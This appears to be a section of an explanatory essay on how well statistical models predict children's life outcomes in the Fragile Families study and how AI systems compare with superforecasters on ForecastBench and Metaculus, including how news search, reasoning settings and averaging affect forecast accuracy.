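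The Fragile Families teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables. With so few cases, simple rules are hard to beat, and regularised methods mostly keep the extra variables from harming a model's predictions without gaining much from them. But variance can't fully explain the low scores, because the four-variable model had very little variance and also predicted poorly.

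### What the survey could not know

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed. They interviewed 73 people, and chose many of the families because the child's grades were much higher or lower than the best entry predicted. The main interviewer for each family didn't know which.

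They divide prediction errors into learning error, which covers bias and variance, and irreducible error, which is the noise in the formula above. Based on the interviews, they suggest three sources of irreducible error. The grades below are on the American scale from 1 to 4, where 4 is best.

The first is an event that happens after the data end. A girl the researchers call Bella had a settled childhood, and the best entry predicted that her average grade at 15 would be 3.06. Then her father died and her mother became depressed, and her actual average was 1.50. The same entry predicted 3.15 for a boy called Charles, but he got 1.75 in the one term that counted, when he was taking online classes in the basement and playing video games there. His grades recovered once his mother found out.

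A survey can also miss something it could have measured. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school on many mornings, her grandparents made room for her and her mother in their basement, and an aunt gave her mother a job. The best entry predicted an average of 3.04, and Lola got 3.75. In other cases, the survey measures something too coarsely. Questions about family relationships could hardly convey how bad things were for Hennessy, who sometimes cried in class. She fought constantly with her mother, who hinted that she might not live long. Hennessy's predicted average was 2.71 and her actual average was 1.25.

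These stories are persuasive, but almost any surprising outcome has a story once someone looks for it. Some children keep up their grades after their fathers die, so a father's death doesn't fully explain why another child's grades fell. The interviews also can't show how much of the total error was irreducible, because they covered only forty families, many chosen for being hard to predict. A more useful finding is that what mattered differed from family to family, and the interviews did not turn up a short list of questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

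The researchers call this error irreducible only for a given set of variables and a given date. A survey that asked about neighbours could have picked up Lola's helper. Bella's father died after her ninth birthday, so even a mind that remembered everything recorded by then would have made much the same mistake. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), the journal version of the paper, concluded that such unpredictability should be expected in many tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

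### Newer attempts

The competition covered only six outcomes, which might have been unusually hard to predict. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, from household income to how often the child ate breakfast. They had more than 15,000 variables after preparing the data, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

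The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A few outcomes were much more predictable, including whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63) and the child's height (0.62).

The researchers compared each winning model with a regression on a single, automatically picked variable. The median gain in R² was 0.01, and even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes it was only 0.06. The gain was larger for height, where the best single variable, the child's sex, gave an R² of 0.33 and the winning model reached 0.62. But when the researchers added by hand the child's height at age nine relative to other children, the two-variable model also reached 0.62.

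Cantrell and colleagues trained their models on at most about 2,100 families and let each model use no more than 50 variables, so they didn't test whether a method that can handle thousands of variables at once would do better with data on far more people. They used standard methods and left out the newest ones, including models already trained on many other tables of data. They say it is an open question how the newest methods would do on the Fragile Families data.

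In *LifeSentence*, one of the newer approaches, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) write each event in a person's life as a line of text and train a language model with 24 billion parameters to predict what comes next. The model has already been trained on a great deal of text about how lives tend to go, which might make up for the small number of people in most surveys. This could reduce the formula's variance, because the model doesn't have to learn everything from a few thousand families, but it can't reduce the noise from later events.

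Asking the right question can matter more than the model or the sample size. Cantrell and colleagues describe a study by Sivak and colleagues that predicted who would have or adopt a child, using either a small survey or a large set of government records. The survey gave better predictions, largely because it asked people whether they wanted children.

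## Forecasting world events

The teams that tried to predict children's lives had data that ended six years before the outcomes. Someone forecasting an election or the price of oil can keep reading news until the last day, and a machine can read far more of it than a person. Forecasting world events also tests general judgement, because one forecaster may face questions about a court case, an outbreak and a rocket launch in the same week. In 2026 AI systems roughly matched the best human forecasters, and experiments that change one part of a system at a time give some idea why.

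### Scoring forecasts and guarding the answers

Forecasting contests often average the Brier score (the squared error, so lower is better) over many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a rocket launch a 90 per cent chance, the fall of a government 70 per cent and a strike 20 per cent. The rocket launches, the government survives and nobody strikes. The scores are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, an average of 0.18. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

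Forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they actually believe. If the government really had a 70 per cent chance of falling, a forecast of 70 per cent would score 0.21 on average (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). An exaggerated forecast of 100 per cent would average 0.30 and a hedged one of 50 per cent 0.25, both of which are worse. But scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable, because some sets are easier. If only 15 per cent of the events in a set happen, someone who says 15 per cent every time scores 0.13.

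A good score means little if the forecaster could look up the answer. ForecastBench, a running comparison of AI and human forecasters, avoids this by asking about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, as Epoch AI explains. The forecasting platform Metaculus also has to stop bots (programs that submit forecasts) from copying people. In the tournament described in its *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus opened each question to bots for only an hour and a half and hid the human professionals' forecasts from them.

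Many researchers instead test models on past questions and give them only news from before a cut-off date, but later news can slip through. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, restricted their searches by date and still had to remove articles published after the cut-off. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, relied on the date when a crawler saved each article, because the stated publication dates ran from 1995 to 2029. According to Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), tests on past questions have not yet proved that any bot equals the best human forecasters.

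### Where AI forecasters stand

Forecasting models are usually compared with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters still led ForecastBench in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Models had already overtaken the public, whose median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year.

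By July 2026 the difference in accuracy between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best AI system came from Cassi AI. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still trail them by at least the observed margin 41 per cent of the time by chance. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was 14 to 16 per cent. These results are consistent with parity but don't prove it. Lightning Rod, which had its own system in the contest, reported in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* that the superforecasters still held first place that summer.

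ForecastBench gives equal weight to two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset questions" from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, while "market questions" come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above them on market questions.

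Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The comparison therefore depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time, as the institute acknowledges. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its objection is sound. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Another weakness of market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had scored worse than a program that merely repeated that price would have, and that none had reliably beaten it. A high rank on market questions may therefore show mainly that a system can tell when to keep the market price as its forecast.

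Metaculus has compared AI with people who were forecasting at the same time. In spring 2026 ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus combined each group's forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it scored the bots by the probability each team had given to what happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

The bots averaged −1.25, roughly the score they would get if they gave an outcome an 80 per cent chance and the professionals gave it 81. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead may have been luck. In the comparable tournament a year earlier, the bots averaged −20.03, equivalent to giving 66 per cent when the professionals gave 81. However, nine of the ten professionals individually scored more points than any bot.

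A few months later AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The contest, which ran over the summer of 2026 and ended in September, included questions on the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. No bot had reached the top ten until September 2025, when the start-up Mantic came eighth out of 549 entrants, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025).

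The winning bot belonged to Jeffrey Liang, a Texan who spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The newspaper does not describe how the bot works, and it gives neither the number of questions nor the winning margin, so it is hard to judge how decisive the victory was. At the time, the bot was also leading a separate contest for AI systems, which makes pure luck less likely. But the Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

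### What reading the news adds

Research on these systems largely follows *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Its system used language models to split a question into smaller ones, search for news, discard irrelevant articles and summarise the rest. Versions of GPT-4 then read up to 15 summaries and made six forecasts, which the system averaged. On 914 questions, the system's Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of people on the platforms that posed the questions.

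Halawi and colleagues then removed the extra training they had given one of the system's models, and the score worsened to 0.186. When they also removed the news, it worsened to 0.206. The news had therefore improved the score by 0.020, almost three times as much as the training had.

Other comparisons range from a much larger gain to a serious loss. The table adds Lu and Zhang's results for two small models and results for the AIA Forecaster, a system that accelxr describes in *Automated Oracle*.

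| System | Brier score without news | Brier score with news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 system (Halawi and colleagues) | 0.206 | 0.186 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.361 | 0.100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Lu and Zhang) | 0.159 | 0.250 |
| Hermes 3 8B (Lu and Zhang) | 0.192 | 0.226 |

The AIA Forecaster's gain from search is less impressive than it looks, because much of it comes from a poor starting point. Without search, the system did worse than someone who always says 50 per cent. The test also covered only 64 questions.

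The small models did worse with news because they treated almost any article on a subject as evidence that the event would happen. Qwen's average forecast rose from 33 to 49 per cent, although only 15 per cent of the events happened. The articles made its probabilities less accurate, but it ranked likely events above unlikely ones about as well as before, with AUC rising slightly from 0.71 to 0.72. Newspapers probably encourage this error, since they report at length on mergers that might happen and seldom mention ones that nobody is planning.

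Stronger models can make similar mistakes. Karkar and Chopra gave four models 150 questions, with and without ten news extracts each. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 63 to 66 per cent, while the other three models lost two to four points. These are differences of only a few questions, but the individual cases are informative:

- Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model said no. After reading about "record highs" it changed its answer to yes, and was wrong.
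- A model correctly doubted that American tariffs on China would exceed 150 per cent by the end of June. It changed its mind after reading headlines that called such a rise likely.
- A model correctly predicted that applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The news extracts were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered a question about that instead.

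In each case the model could take in the articles. It went wrong in judging how much they had to do with the question.

### Early news, late news and more news

Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tested ten newer models on 150 questions from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Each model forecast every question at five points in its life, with and without web search, but never saw the market price. The researchers measured skill relative to that price:

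skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A model as accurate as the market has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has negative skill. Search improved the overall skill of all ten models, but the benefit depended heavily on timing. The table shows the average change across the models.

| When the model made its forecast | Average change in skill from search |
|---|---|
| Just after the market opened | +0.06 |
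| A quarter of the way through | +0.20 |
| Halfway | +0.23 |
| Three-quarters of the way through | +0.34 |
| Just before it closed | +1.18 |

Part of this rise comes from dividing the improvement by the market's own error, which shrinks as the event approaches and makes the same improvement look larger. Even so, search added almost nothing at the start, when a forecaster would most need a broad understanding of the situation. It seems to help mainly by supplying recent developments that have nearly settled the question. Traders had those developments too, and just before the market closed, every model was much less accurate than the market price.

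Search also made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and timing. On political questions, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search, with a skill of −0.005. With search, its skill fell to −0.484, meaning its squared error was about 48 per cent larger than the market's. There were only 30 political questions and the paper gives no margins of error, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

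The evidence is less clear on whether reading more articles helps than on whether reading any does. Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.175 when it had found at least five relevant articles, slightly better than its usual 0.179. But the human crowd also improved on those forecasts, from 0.149 to 0.142, so the questions were probably easier. In *TimeSeek*, Claude Opus 4.5 did best when it made four to seven searches and worse when it made 13 or more. But a model may search more when a question is difficult, so this comparison doesn't show whether the extra searches helped or hurt.

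*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) tested this more directly by giving small models either the latest news item on a question or every item since an earlier date. The full history did not consistently help, and it often made the two larger models worse at judging which way the forecast should move. They more often reported a change when the human forecast had stayed the same. Small models often use long inputs poorly, so this result may not apply to the newest models.

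### Updating, covering more questions and averaging

A machine can do well in a tournament by updating promptly, even if it doesn't understand any single question better than a person. Suppose a question stays open for 100 days, news on day 40 raises the chance of an event from 20 to 90 per cent, and the event then happens. A bot that changes its forecast the same day has an average Brier score of 0.26. A person who makes the same change two weeks later scores a worse 0.35. The Cup rewards promptness because it gives the most points to whoever is closest to the truth for longest.

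Answering more questions also helps an entrant's ranking, because Metaculus ranks entrants by total points. In a combined ranking of professionals and bots from spring 2026, the bot Preseen-Chestnut had the fifth-best average score among the top 20 entrants but placed 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. A bot that runs reliably can answer every question, whereas a person with a job may have to choose which ones to answer.

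The spring comparison largely removed the advantages of promptness and coverage, because both teams answered the same questions and Metaculus scored only the forecasts that stood when each question closed. The professionals kept a small lead, so promptness and coverage may have contributed to the AI victory in the Cup. The bots may also have improved in the months between the two contests.

Averaging forecasts reduces error without any extra reading. If two forecasts give an event a 90 and a 50 per cent chance and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, an average of 0.13. The average forecast, 70 per cent, scores 0.09. The reduction in error always equals the variance of the forecasts, here 0.2² or 0.04, so averaging doesn't help when every forecaster makes the same mistake.

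Combining forecasts from several models improves accuracy in practice, but the gains are limited. Metaculus found that the best single bot scored −4.51 against professional forecasters, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In *TimeSeek*, averaging the best pair of models raised skill from −0.068 to −0.041. Lee and colleagues call this a 40 per cent reduction in the loss, but the squared error fell by only about 2.5 per cent. People benefit from averaging too, and the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench is for their median forecast.

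Lu and Zhang's small Qwen model gained more from reading the articles separately, with less in its context at once. The median of its forecasts, one from each article and one made without any, scored 0.222, compared with 0.250 when it read the articles together (lower is better).

### Better models

The choice of model has mattered a great deal. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same instructions, most of them differing only in the language model. It also tested eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored higher with more reasoning. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 points per question at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one, using the same news service. If the setting made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, this would happen by chance about once in 256 tries. Every pair answered the same questions, however, so a chance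 result is more likely than that.

Newer models were usually better, but not always. GPT-5.2 scored less than GPT-5.1 and about the same as the older o3.

Changing how bots searched for news had a much less certain effect than reasoning longer. Eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements, and luck could account for most of the differences in their scores. The range of plausible scores for the bot using AskNews, the service Metaculus normally uses, overlapped with the range for a bot that did no research. These results don't show that news is useless.

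Software that organises a model's research also improves its forecasts. In autumn 2025 the five best bots with such software beat simpler bots by 5 to 11 points per question, which Metaculus equates to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. The software usually combines several searches, repeated forecasts, checking and averaging, so this gain can't be credited to reading alone.

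### Diligence or insight

Sceptics say that these contests reward diligence more than insight. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and mostly drawn from datasets. Even some market questions are about a commodity price on a given date or the number of casualties in a continuing war. A forecaster can do fairly well on these by looking up the latest figure and how much it usually changes.

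The spring tournament's results give some support to this view. The bots did better than the professionals on questions with a numerical answer (3.47) but worse on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice ones (−5.02). Metaculus warns against giving much weight to such small samples.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues that diligence can replace much of what people call judgement. Human forecasters often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, while a model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour. For one Cup question, a system from the company Preseen read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. The author works with Preseen, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the company. An accurate forecast is just as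 useful whether it came from insight or from reading 500 documents.

This is good evidence on whether AI forecasts are useful, but it gives less support to Bostrom's idea of a mind that grasps complex relationships because it can hold more information at once. The systems that have published methods work by searching in steps, summarising what they find and combining several forecasts. They take in more information than a person could in the same time, but they don't need to consider all of it together.

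Long-range and conditional questions would test understanding more directly. The Cup's questions extend only about four months ahead, and good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to score their predictions over several years. An example of a conditional question is how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A forecaster can't answer that just by finding the latest figure, because the answer depends on how one event would change another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told its author that the systems were probably still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and the institute is preparing a new test.
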